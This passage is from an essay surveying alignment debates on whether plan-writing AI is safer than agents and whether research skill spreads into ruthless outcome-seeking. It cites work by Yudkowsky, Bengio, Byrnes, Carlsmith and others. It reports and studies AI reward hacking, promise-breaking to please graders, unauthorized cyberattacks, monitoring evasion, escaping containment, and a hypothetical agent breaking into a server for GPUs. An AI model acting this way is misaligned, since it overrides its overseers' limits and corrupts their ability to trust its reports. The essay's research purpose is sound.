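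In a sense, this follows from premise 4, since a system has less to exploit when there are fewer loopholes. The repairs were also simple, which is encouraging. But Thaman could make them because somebody knew where the loopholes were, and a stronger system might find others. Training has the same problem, because developers can penalize only the cheating they detect. A falling rate of detected cheating may mean that a model has become more honest or that its remaining cheats are harder to see.

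Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long project. If an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in a hundred runs is about 55%. For a team writing software, that may mean an afternoon of repairs. It would matter far more if a single cheat could do irreversible damage.

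## Is a system that only writes plans safer than one that acts?

The agents in these tests could run commands, so a bad plan took effect as soon as the agent chose it. If a system can only write plans, people still have to decide whether to follow them. In 2021 Ngo asked whether such a system could do the thinking that hard tasks need without posing the same danger.

### Planning for situations that aren't real

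Ngo imagined a program that takes in a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation can be fictional, such as a fire in a palace that doesn't exist. To write a good plan for putting out the fire, the program has to search over plans, predicting how the smoke would spread and what frightened guests would do, and comparing several ways of responding. But it doesn't choose its answer in order to get a fire put out, because there is no fire. Ngo concluded that the program does consequentialist reasoning but isn't a consequentialist, since that would also require using this skill to choose its own actions.

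Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and thought such a planner might be somewhat safer than an agent. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, since a system that had practised only on fictional situations might still develop goals about the real world. A plan that would kill or manipulate people in a fictional situation might also kill or manipulate its readers. Anyone could also type in a description of the real world, and the same program, unchanged, would then be planning for reality, "one line of outer shell command away" from acting on its plans.

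Soares pointed out that some listeners would still see a difference, since the planner only describes actions and an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but he didn't think this made the planner safe. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype an AI's DNA sequence for nanomachines into an email to the laboratory. In his view the danger comes from "the work you're trying to do", however the AI does it. He joked that he could easily write a safe program that outputs a plan for saving the world. It would print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" and would be safe because it left all the difficult thinking to Richard.

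Ngo still hoped that training could produce plans that were almost entirely helpful, with very little manipulation, especially if the AI could give only a short outline. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal even if it spent only 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators. An accountant could plan a fraud in 1% of a working year, which is about 20 hours. A short outline leaves less room for that kind of thinking to reach the reader, but also less room for useful detail.

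### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky wanted people to see this danger without imagining an AI's motives. He had described a suitable device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The Outcome Pump is an imaginary time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind and makes no plans. The user gives each possible outcome $o$ a reset probability $r(o)$. If $P(o)$ is the outcome's ordinary probability, the chance that it is the one that finally happens is

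$$P'(o) = \frac{P(o)\,(1 - r(o))}{\sum_{x} P(x)\,(1 - r(x))}$$

If a fair coin flip is reset 99% of the time when it lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user makes a reset less likely the further his mother is from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Even if an explosion is a thousand times less likely than a rescue to begin with, the pump makes the explosion the more likely outcome if it is more than a thousand times as likely to escape a reset.

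The pump also has a regret button, and time almost always resets if the user presses it. But a burning beam kills the user before they can press it. Human approval of written plans has the same weakness, because a search for plans that nobody rejects may find one that leaves people unable to object.

The pump shows that strong selection for a badly chosen outcome can be deadly without any agent. But it is a poor model of a planner because it changes the world directly and gives nobody a plan to read. It also can't understand English, whereas a modern language model would infer that the user wants their mother alive. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying he had never claimed AI would fail to understand human values. His point was that a safe criterion has to contain a great deal of information about them. A planner might have an accurate model of what the user wants and still choose its plan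 by a different criterion.

Soares summarized this view as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". On this view, a plan that can recover from setbacks is dangerous whether a mind or a time machine produced it. Soares added that people want such a plan to correct for every disturbance except their own attempts to stop or redirect it. But a written plan can get back on course only through the people who follow it. An instruction to ignore orders to stop has no effect if those people refuse to obey it, so the danger depends heavily on whether they understand what they are doing.

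### A list of every plan that cures cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) is Raemon's partly fictional account of a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Nobody has chosen or carried out any of them. He expects most of the plans that work to involve acquiring resources in ways that harm people, because resources help with almost everything and human values take a lot of information to specify. The difficulty therefore lies in specifying a search that finds an acceptable plan, and it is the same for an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, as for an agent.

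Wentworth thinks people who suggest asking the oracle for 100 plans and throwing out the bad ones underestimate how rare good plans are. Suppose an acceptable plan has to meet 20 separate requirements, and a plan that cures cancer has an even chance of meeting each. Only one in $2^{20}$ such plans, or about one in a million, meets them all. Someone would have to read about a million plans to find an acceptable one, and would also have to recognize it.

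But this treats every plan as equally likely to come up. As Turner argued about minds in general, training affects which plans a system thinks of, and a model trained on medical writing will start with the sort of plan doctors propose. Wentworth's list shows how much training has to achieve, but we can't infer from it what a trained oracle would print.

Ngo raised a different objection in the comments. He replaced "cure cancer" in the argument with other tasks, including beating a grandmaster at chess, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, because programmers can easily specify a safe search for a plan that beats a grandmaster, even though such a plan is hard for people to find. Ngo was willing to grant the argument for taking over the galaxy, but this leaves open why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than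 like winning at chess. He accepted that a more agentic system would do these tasks better, but denied that a system had to be highly agentic to do them very well.

Another commenter tried to make the argument work even for chess. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to win might tell the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster, realizing that the player knew about an affair, would lose on purpose.

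Chess programs never suggest this because they can output only legal moves and predict only what happens on the board. They search very hard, but they are safe because their search covers so little. They would be just as safe if they moved the pieces themselves. A cancer researcher can set up a similarly narrow search by asking for a molecule that binds to a particular protein. A request for a complete plan to cure cancer is much broader, because the plan has to cover patients, hospitals and regulators.

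### A script for getting paperclips

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the online writer Veedrac, describes how a system with no aims of its own could produce an agent. A user asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script. The script prompts the same model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

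The user decides not to run the script. If they had, it might have crashed or placed a few unwanted orders. Veedrac also imagines the script adding memory and coordination until a swarm of programs is pursuing paperclips with all the computing power it can reach. The model wrote the script because a program that keeps trying ideas is a good answer to the question, not because it had any such goal. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from extreme ability at general tasks, which an agent only puts to use.

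The first part of the story is believable, but the growth of the swarm depends on many things going right. One reader complained that *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* presents an intuition as if it were an argument. Veedrac also concedes to Ngo that the user can easily not run the script, and that this would be much harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get them to run it.

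### Plans that nobody can check

Shah argued that a written plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realize where it leads, whereas an agent doesn't need anyone to approve its plan. Restricting AI to writing plans therefore raises the level of ability at which it becomes lethal, and Shah saw a reasonable chance that measures like this would be enough until AI could help make the world safe. Yudkowsky thought they would hardly help, because a plan powerful enough to save the world is also dangerous when humans carry it out.

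Shah's argument works best for short plans, but even those can contain mistakes that are easy to miss. Veedrac's script is only eight lines long, yet it misspells a variable name, so the ideas would never reach the step that is supposed to turn them into code.

Suppose an AI writes a plan with 10,000 steps for building and running a drug factory. At a minute per step, one person could read it in about a month of full-time work. But two harmless steps can be dangerous together, such as storing two particular chemicals in the same room. The plan contains about 50 million pairs of steps, and checking each pair for a minute would take one person about 400 working years. Reviewers could therefore approve a dangerous plan even if nothing in it was meant to deceive them, because they couldn't check every pair.

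Software can help people check plans, as Lean could check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Lean has exact rules for what counts as a valid step in a proof, and nobody has written equivalent rules for whether a factory will hurt anyone. People could refuse every plan they can't check, which would keep Shah's protection but give up some of the most ambitious projects.

The staff could also carry out the plan in stages and check the results of each. A hard task would probably require this anyway, because no plan can cover obstacles that nobody has foreseen. The staff would keep going back to the AI for new instructions, and each time they would have a chance to stop, which they might not get with an agent that worked unattended. But the staff and the AI together would then behave like an agent, as the engineers and the AI did in the rocket example. If the staff came to approve every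 new step because the last one had worked, their approval would provide little protection.

### Does science need an agent?

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that solving hard new problems doesn't require searching over plans by their outcomes. They hold that an AI can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. Their proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to understand the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities.

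Yudkowsky had argued that designing experiments is itself a search over actions. Bengio and colleagues hold that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs. A standard way to do this is to score each experiment $e$ by how much it should reduce uncertainty about which theory $T$ is true:

$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - \sum_r P(r \mid e)\, H(T \mid r, e)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits, and $r$ is a possible result. If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. An experiment gains nothing if both theories predict the same result. If one theory gives a positive result a 90% chance and the other 10%, the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. The AI supplies the probabilities, a simple program ranks the experiments, and a scientist picks one.

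This is still plan search, so Yudkowsky was right on that point. But the search uses a narrow criterion, and the AI that makes the predictions has no goal that favors one experiment over another. Harmful experiments can still meet the criterion. Releasing a new virus in a city, for example, would teach researchers a great deal about how it spreads. For such cases, Bengio and colleagues propose also using the AI as a guardrail that would estimate the chance of harm from a proposed action and block the action if the risk is too high.

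Letting a scientist choose what to test slows research less in biology than it would in mathematics. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost, but each biomedical test is slow and expensive. If an experiment takes six weeks, an hour of human review adds about 0.1% to the time. Zitnik describes the AI continually reviewing hypotheses against new results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

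The AI also has to remain a mere predictor, which ordinary training could undermine. A forecast that a bank will fail can frighten customers into withdrawing their money, which makes the forecast come true. If developers reward an AI whenever its published forecasts come true, they may teach it to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

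LawZero, which Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, has since developed this into "consequence-invariant" training. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but that causing the change doesn't improve its training score. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) distinguishes between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions to influence what happens. Ngo drew a very similar distinction in 2021, and LawZero proposes a training method to support it.

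LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into the actions available to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. Making an AI write plans instead of acting restricts only its available actions. The system the paper proposes is meant to be limited in its pursuit of goals as well.

LawZero describes its safety argument as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio's group was still building the system in November 2026, so the proposal isn't yet an example of hard science done without an agent.

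In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. An AI that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as someone treats its classifications as moves. DeepMind's chess network, which only predicts Stockfish's judgements, became a strong player in this way.

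A defender of the proposal replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs for causing certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's answers should depend on what is true, regardless of what people plan to do with them. The chess network also fits this reply, because it plays well but was never rewarded in training for persuading anyone to play or for stopping an opponent from leaving.

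Two further objections are harder to answer. If agency helps in curing cancer, a pure predictor may need much more computing power to do as well as an agent, and the extra power might make hidden agency more likely. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be. Someone also asked what happens if people ask an oracle for the code to run a robot and then install it. Even a truthful answer would be a program that pursues a goal, much like Veedrac's script.

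### What happened to language models

People did turn language models into agents, using loops much like the one in that script. A program gives the model a task, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Yudkowsky and Veedrac were therefore right that very little code separates a system that writes plans from one that acts. Companies also had good commercial reasons to add that code, so a model that only writes plans may not stay that way for long.

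But in the 2025 discussion of Bengio's paper, a commenter observed that wrapping a model in such a loop still produced bad agents. The agents of 2026 have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which Ngo's planner and Bengio's predictor are supposed to do without. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training ordinary chatbots to please people already makes them "care" about the effects of their answers, so they aren't pure predictors even when they only write.

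Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. We can't tell from these incidents whether the loop or the training was responsible, because the agents had both.

Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models helps separate the effect of training from the effect of being able to act. Both models could run commands in the same tests, so that ability can't explain why R1-Zero, which had far more reinforcement learning, cheated much more often than V3. The result fits Ngo's and Bengio's view that a system's training matters more than the few lines of code that let it act. But V3 wasn't a pure predictor, and the tasks were much easier than curing cancer. A better test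 would use similar code to let a highly capable predictor of Bengio's kind act. LawZero is now researching how to build agents from its predictor.

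## Does skill at planning research carry over to seeking outcomes by any means?

Suppose an AI agent has to finish a six-month machine-learning research project. It sets an objective, breaks it into smaller ones, runs experiments and changes its plans when experiments fail. In the third month it runs short of computing power, and there are idle GPUs on a server it has no permission to use. If the agent searches for any route to its goal, it will consider breaking in, whereas if it plans only with ordinary research steps, it may ask for a bigger budget or run a smaller experiment.

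Gillen and Matt MacDermott, another AI safety researcher, argue about a case like this in an online dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*. MacDermott accepts that an AI can't do such a project without pursuing goals capably. But he thinks its goals could be *context-dependent*, meaning it pursues them capably in some situations or by some methods but not others. In his view, a research AI might be able to hack into the server or steal another group's results but have no reason to. He considers an AI with the same goal in every context much more obviously dangerous.

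Gillen first took this to mean an ordinary planner with a list of forbidden methods. He agreed that such a system could exist and stay stable, but he thought getting the list into an AI would be about as hard as getting the right goal into it. MacDermott instead meant an AI that learns from records of human researchers and becomes good at combining their habits in new ways. It has no rule against taking GPUs, but it doesn't consider doing so because that wasn't part of any habit it learned.

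He added that a system can plan in some activities and not in others. It might look many moves ahead in chess but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard. He also treated breadth of knowledge as separate from breadth of planning. An AI could know enough about break-ins to write a good security manual without using that knowledge when it plans its own work. Developers might therefore train a knowledgeable model to do research, miss a few of its bad strategies, and end up with something "superhumanly useful without being extremely dangerous".

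### The habit of finding what is missing

Gillen agreed that the two axes are separate in weak systems but expected them to converge in strong ones. Researchers constantly discover that they lack a fact, a method or a tool, then work out where to get it and do so. An AI capable of research would have practised this in thousands of variations, so it would be strange if it looked everywhere for what it needed except in its knowledge of servers. Gillen didn't rule out MacDermott's AI, since the habit might fail to carry over to some odd set of situations. But he thought an AI with habits that narrow would also fail on new research problems, which this AI can solve by assumption.

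He said that in any genuinely novel six-month project, he could find more than ten parts that depart further from the training data than taking the GPUs does. Taking them involves noticing the shortage, finding the server, and trying one way to get in after another, such as looking for stored passwords or tricking someone into giving access. Inventing a new concept seems to depart further from the data than any of these steps.

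MacDermott had no refutation and said he might need to think about it for a while. Both saw that "different" was poorly defined, because what matters is how different two tasks are for the network, and people may judge that badly. MacDermott later gave the example that some language models can say Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, although a person would consider the two questions almost the same. Gillen replied that a particular fact may be hard to retrieve, but the general procedures for finding it, such as thinking of a hundred related things, work for any subject.

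Gillen's argument gives more reason to think that the AI could take the GPUs than that it would, and they agreed that whether it would was the question that mattered. Records of research also show that scientists who are short of resources apply for money, borrow equipment or settle for less. An AI that learned from those records would have learned that the usual response to a shortage is to ask. Gillen's argument is stronger for an AI that developers train by rewarding results, because stolen GPUs improve the results as much as borrowed ones unless somebody notices the theft.

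### Would a habit survive six months?

MacDermott then tried to show that training can change an AI's behaviour without changing its goals. In his example, developers train a research AI to answer "blah" whenever its prompt contains "blah". He was more than 80% confident that the AI would usually learn a simple shortcut rather than start searching for ways to produce the word. Gillen came to agree about a single word, but not about longer behaviour.

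In a harder example, GPT-4 monitors the AI's reasoning and rewards it for doing research in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. MacDermott expected this to affect which ideas occurred to the AI, so it would miss some methods that worked. Turner's account, in which values influence which plans a mind thinks of at all, leads to a similar prediction.

Gillen thought the change could end up in many different parts of the AI, and that its location would matter. If the style were only a habit, the AI might notice after months of reading other people's work that it rarely had certain kinds of idea, and might practise having them, as it would fix any other weakness. If the style were one of its goals, the AI would probably keep it even after discovering that it slowed the research down.

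MacDermott and Gillen ran out of time and published the dialogue unfinished. Both accepted that training can give an AI considerations other than its goals. MacDermott expected these to persist in new situations, while Gillen expected the AI's goal-seeking to often override them. They had hardly discussed reflection, in which an AI reconsiders its own aims and habits, although Gillen thought it was probably the biggest obstacle to MacDermott's proposal. A commenter hoped that developers could stop an AI from rethinking its highest aims while leaving it free to rethink its experiments. Someone replied that the block would have to hold while the AI worked for six months on a seemingly impossible problem, even though the block was getting in the way of the solution.

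### Byrnes's two sources of ability

In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes gives a broader reason to expect artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. By "ruthless" he means willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that is useful, with no concern for who lives or dies. He starts from the fact that random actions practically never produce a successful company or a new science. If an AI produces one, something must explain how it found the right actions, and Byrnes knows of only two explanations that could work.

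In one approach, the AI searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do. Byrnes thinks these methods produce ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it. For example, an AI that aims to make a person happy may settle on drugging them, and an AI that developers punish for lying learns to avoid getting caught.

In the other approach, the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does that. This doesn't lead to ruthlessness by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless. Byrnes believes that language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, and he doesn't expect today's models to behave like the ruthless AI he describes.

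But Byrnes expects imitation to stop being enough. He imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans did something similar when they invented writing, science and industry with nobody to supply the answers. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning from their own discoveries, and they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Errors would accumulate if they kept whatever seemed right, but if they kept what worked, Byrnes argues, results would slowly replace human example as the source of their behaviour.

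Suppose the models start with one unit of human text and each year in the box adds one unit of new training. After 99 years, human text makes up 1% of the total training. A commenter suggested that developers could keep adding lessons in good character. If those lessons made up 5% of each year's training, their share of the total would approach 5% and remain there, however long the models stayed in the box. Nobody knows whether that would be enough while the rest of the training rewarded results. Byrnes would expect a superintelligence to work out what the people checking its character wanted to see.

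Other commenters doubted that imitation and the pursuit of outcomes are the only two explanations. For example, people also learn from things that surprise them, which isn't imitation or obviously the pursuit of an outcome. Byrnes answered that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess about current research, but it doesn't prove that no such approach exists.

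One development that Byrnes said might make him doubt his view of language models was reinforcement learning producing results that the original imitative model had almost no chance of producing. The proofs of late 2026 came from models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. If most of their ability still came from imitation, then imitation can achieve more than his essay suggests. If it came from reinforcement learning, then training on outcomes has made models much more capable, while some of them rarely cheat. But a few months of proofs are a much easier test than the sealed box, which requires building new fields on top of other new fields.

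### The example of human scientists

People plan well enough to have built an industrial civilization, and most of them aren't ruthless. A biologist who needs a better microscope applies for a grant and rarely considers blackmailing a colleague who has one. So at least in people, skill at planning research can exist without a tendency to seek outcomes by any means.

Byrnes accepts this and answers that evolution gave people social instincts that make them care about their friends and want to fit in. He thinks the brain learns by something like reinforcement learning, with an unusual built-in reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he explores those drives as a starting point for alignment, but says that how to code such a reward for an AI is an unsolved problem. He thinks a solution probably exists, but he doesn't treat the human example as proof, since becoming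 kind may require growing up in a human body, among other people, at human speed.

One commenter found this less mysterious, arguing that humans evolved to really care about their friends because those who only pretended to would usually get caught. The commenter suggested that similar pressure might have a similar effect on AIs, since developers can watch an AI far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes replied that evolution shaped the reward itself, whereas AI developers normally write the reward and let the AI learn from it. He also argued that a clever schemer can copy any honest strategy that works and abandon it when it stops working.

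People can do good science without being ruthless, which refutes the claim that an AI *must* be ruthless to do it. Their example is weaker evidence about what current training will produce, because that training differs so much from evolution and childhood. Scientists have also rarely been able to take whatever they wanted without risking punishment, and there is little historical reason to trust people who could.

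### Is an imitator safe?

If people are mostly safe, a good enough copy of a person might be safe too. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and training that rewards accurate imitation strongly discourages such behavior.

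Cohen and Hutter go on to rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion, two of which concern planning. One, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a person would", so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and pursue X by taking over the world. They reply that the simpler idea doesn't fit the data. A scientist may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but no scientist has ever seized the world's resources to make sure the paper was good. An AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell the difference.

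The other comes from Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI able to predict people's planning must contain an ability to plan, which might pursue ends of its own. Cohen and Hutter answer that this ability only needs to reproduce human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy. Working out a plan also doesn't carry it out. An AI predicting a manager's emails may have to work out how she would get some computers built, but the computers won't get built unless someone sends the emails. Companies now connect models to tools that send emails, but a faithful imitator would send only what the manager would have written.

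Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems trained to imitate people, and they consider some other types of AI a real threat. Their position is compatible with much of what Byrnes says, because they argue that imitators are safe, while he doubts that imitators will be capable enough. One of his commenters objected that a perfect imitator of people would invent new things, as people do. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how the person changes during that month well enough to learn a subject nobody has invented.

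Even a perfect imitator of a person might be unsafe if it had powers that no person has had. A reviewer of a related discussion argued that plenty of people would abuse unlimited power, so an accurate copy of one of them might do the same.

### Imitating an alignment researcher

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described that related discussion with Soares in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). To pinpoint their disagreement, they imagined a network with about a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-3. It learns to predict text so well that it could replace a top alignment researcher, whom they call Alice. Developers then use perhaps ten rounds of reinforcement learning to get it to act exactly as Alice would. Karnofsky chose this method because it seemed unusually safe. It doesn't push the AI to outdo people, and it gives developers few chances to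 reward the wrong thing by mistake.

Soares still expected it to produce an AI that was either dangerous or useless. At first the AI can predict Alice from shallow patterns. For instance, when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she starts on the next. Once she has decoded them all, she has to decide what to do next. To follow her from there, the AI needs habits such as removing obstacles, gaining useful resources and asking what it is really trying to achieve. Without them it will act aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again.

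Soares thought those habits would carry over to new situations much better than Alice's decency would. They work for almost any goal, the training data is full of examples of them, and they tend to correct themselves, since an AI can notice when it is failing to remove an obstacle. Nothing similar corrects a slightly wrong idea of what Alice would refuse to do. The data may not even reveal the error, because a schemer in Alice's position would also avoid murdering people for research money, if only because it would be a bad strategy.

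A commenter under *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* suggested one way that skill at planning research might carry over to seeking outcomes by any means. Researchers who get stuck often ask why they wanted something and how else they could get it. If an AI has to make itself easy for people to correct and finds the task impossible as stated, asking the same questions might lead it to a loophole. The commenter gave this argument much less weight than Soares did.

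Karnofsky put Soares's confidence at about 85% and thought the danger was real but much less likely. He argued that a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid obviously terrible actions, since that is a far lower standard than sharing all human values. He also thought that an AI could do excellent alignment research while being dumb in many other ways and without rethinking its own aims. He based this partly on his own sense of how creative work happens. He also had the impression that several machine-learning researchers understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he was far from confident he had read them correctly.

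Karnofsky and Soares discussed evidence that might change their minds. Karnofsky said Soares should reconsider if AIs became the main contributors to alignment papers that showed real originality and were about as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of respected work. The AIs would also have to still seem silly in important ways and be trained with methods much like those of 2023. Karnofsky would reconsider if AIs were leading work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but did nothing comparable in alignment. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI can do original research, but they don't meet the condition for Soares to reconsider because they aren't about alignment. Soares also warned that he and Karnofsky might disagree about which alignment papers were any good.

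### Rejecting bad options without perfect goals

Gillen thought giving an AI the right prohibitions would be about as hard as giving it the right goals. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a reason to think the prohibitions can be less exact. He accepts that if an AI optimizes the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result may be worthless to people. But he wants developers to build a different kind of AI, one that follows instructions, rejects any option to seize power, and pursues long-term outcomes only when someone tells it to.

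Such an AI would judge some actions by what they are, whatever their results. An honest person in this sense refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI will sometimes act differently, but it may still refuse to lie whenever a lie would help it take over. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize nearly every cat without sharing the human concept of a cat, although it might do badly if someone used it to find the most cat-like image possible.

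This works only if the AI's reluctance outweighs its reasons to seize power. Carlsmith lists what matters: how content the AI is with its permitted options, how much it wants power, how much it fears failing, and how averse it is to the methods involved. In a simplified form, let $G$ be what it would gain from a successful attempt compared with its best permitted option, $L$ what it would lose from a failed one, $p$ the chance of success, and $c$ its aversion to the methods. It makes the attempt only if

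$$pG - (1-p)L > c$$

If $G$ and $L$ are both 10 and $c$ is 5, the AI needs a better than 75% chance of success. If success is certain, the risk of failure no longer deters it, and only an aversion of at least 10 will stop it. Carlsmith accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of assuming that takeover will have almost no downside for the AI. People may be able to keep $p$ low for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with alignment research.

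Carlsmith accepts that an AI that won't lie may turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. If its aversions are too weak, its goal will override them, and if they are too strong, it will be too cautious to be useful. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong prohibitions do. Even so, he calls it "an extremely scary situation" to rely on powerful AIs to refuse power when their motives are strange. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity and was about to start work at Anthropic when he published it.

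### Does learned cheating spread?

Researchers can test part of this dispute by training a model to misbehave in one way and seeing what else it does. In a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, training on reward hacking also increased other misconduct, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper, by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports experiments that measured how far a model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

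Researchers took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training, and trained pairs of them on invented documents. In each pair, one copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

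| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| From early in training | 40% | 24% |
| From late in training | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model to please its grader in general, which affected whether it kept its promises. That supports Gillen's expectation that useful patterns spread. But the late copy usually kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded, so it hadn't learned to finish tasks by any means. Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seeking can depend on context. A model might rely on habits in ordinary chat but reason about graders when its work resembles its training.

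They also studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, whose behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. Both versions came from the same original model, so the extra training probably caused the larger shift, rather than a difference in basic ability.

Anthropic also tested the spread of cheating in a larger model. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) reports that a model the size of Claude Opus, trained in 80 environments known to be hackable, went on to launch unauthorized cyberattacks in simulated tests. It also tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. Gillen could cite the cyberattacks as a very close parallel to breaking into a server for GPUs. But the researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought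 reward beyond the current episode, meaning a single task. MacDermott could cite that as a limit on the model's goals, though it would be less reassuring if an episode were a six-month project.

How developers describe a task in training also affects how far misconduct spreads. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on examples of bad behaviour but changed the prompts to ask for it openly, for instance by requesting code that works only on the supplied test cases. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the bad behaviour and kept most of the useful skills. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same technique against the spread of reward hacking, and Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy.

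These results suggest that developers can teach a skill without also teaching all the misconduct in the examples, which favours MacDermott and Carlsmith. But they don't show that the method would restrain a planner on a long project. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues studied models that misbehave widely after training on insecure code. Training prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented the wider misconduct, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" worked somewhat less well. Even then, the instruction "You write secure code" could bring the misconduct back. Over six months, a research AI would read far more instructions, papers and messages than its developers could test for such effects.
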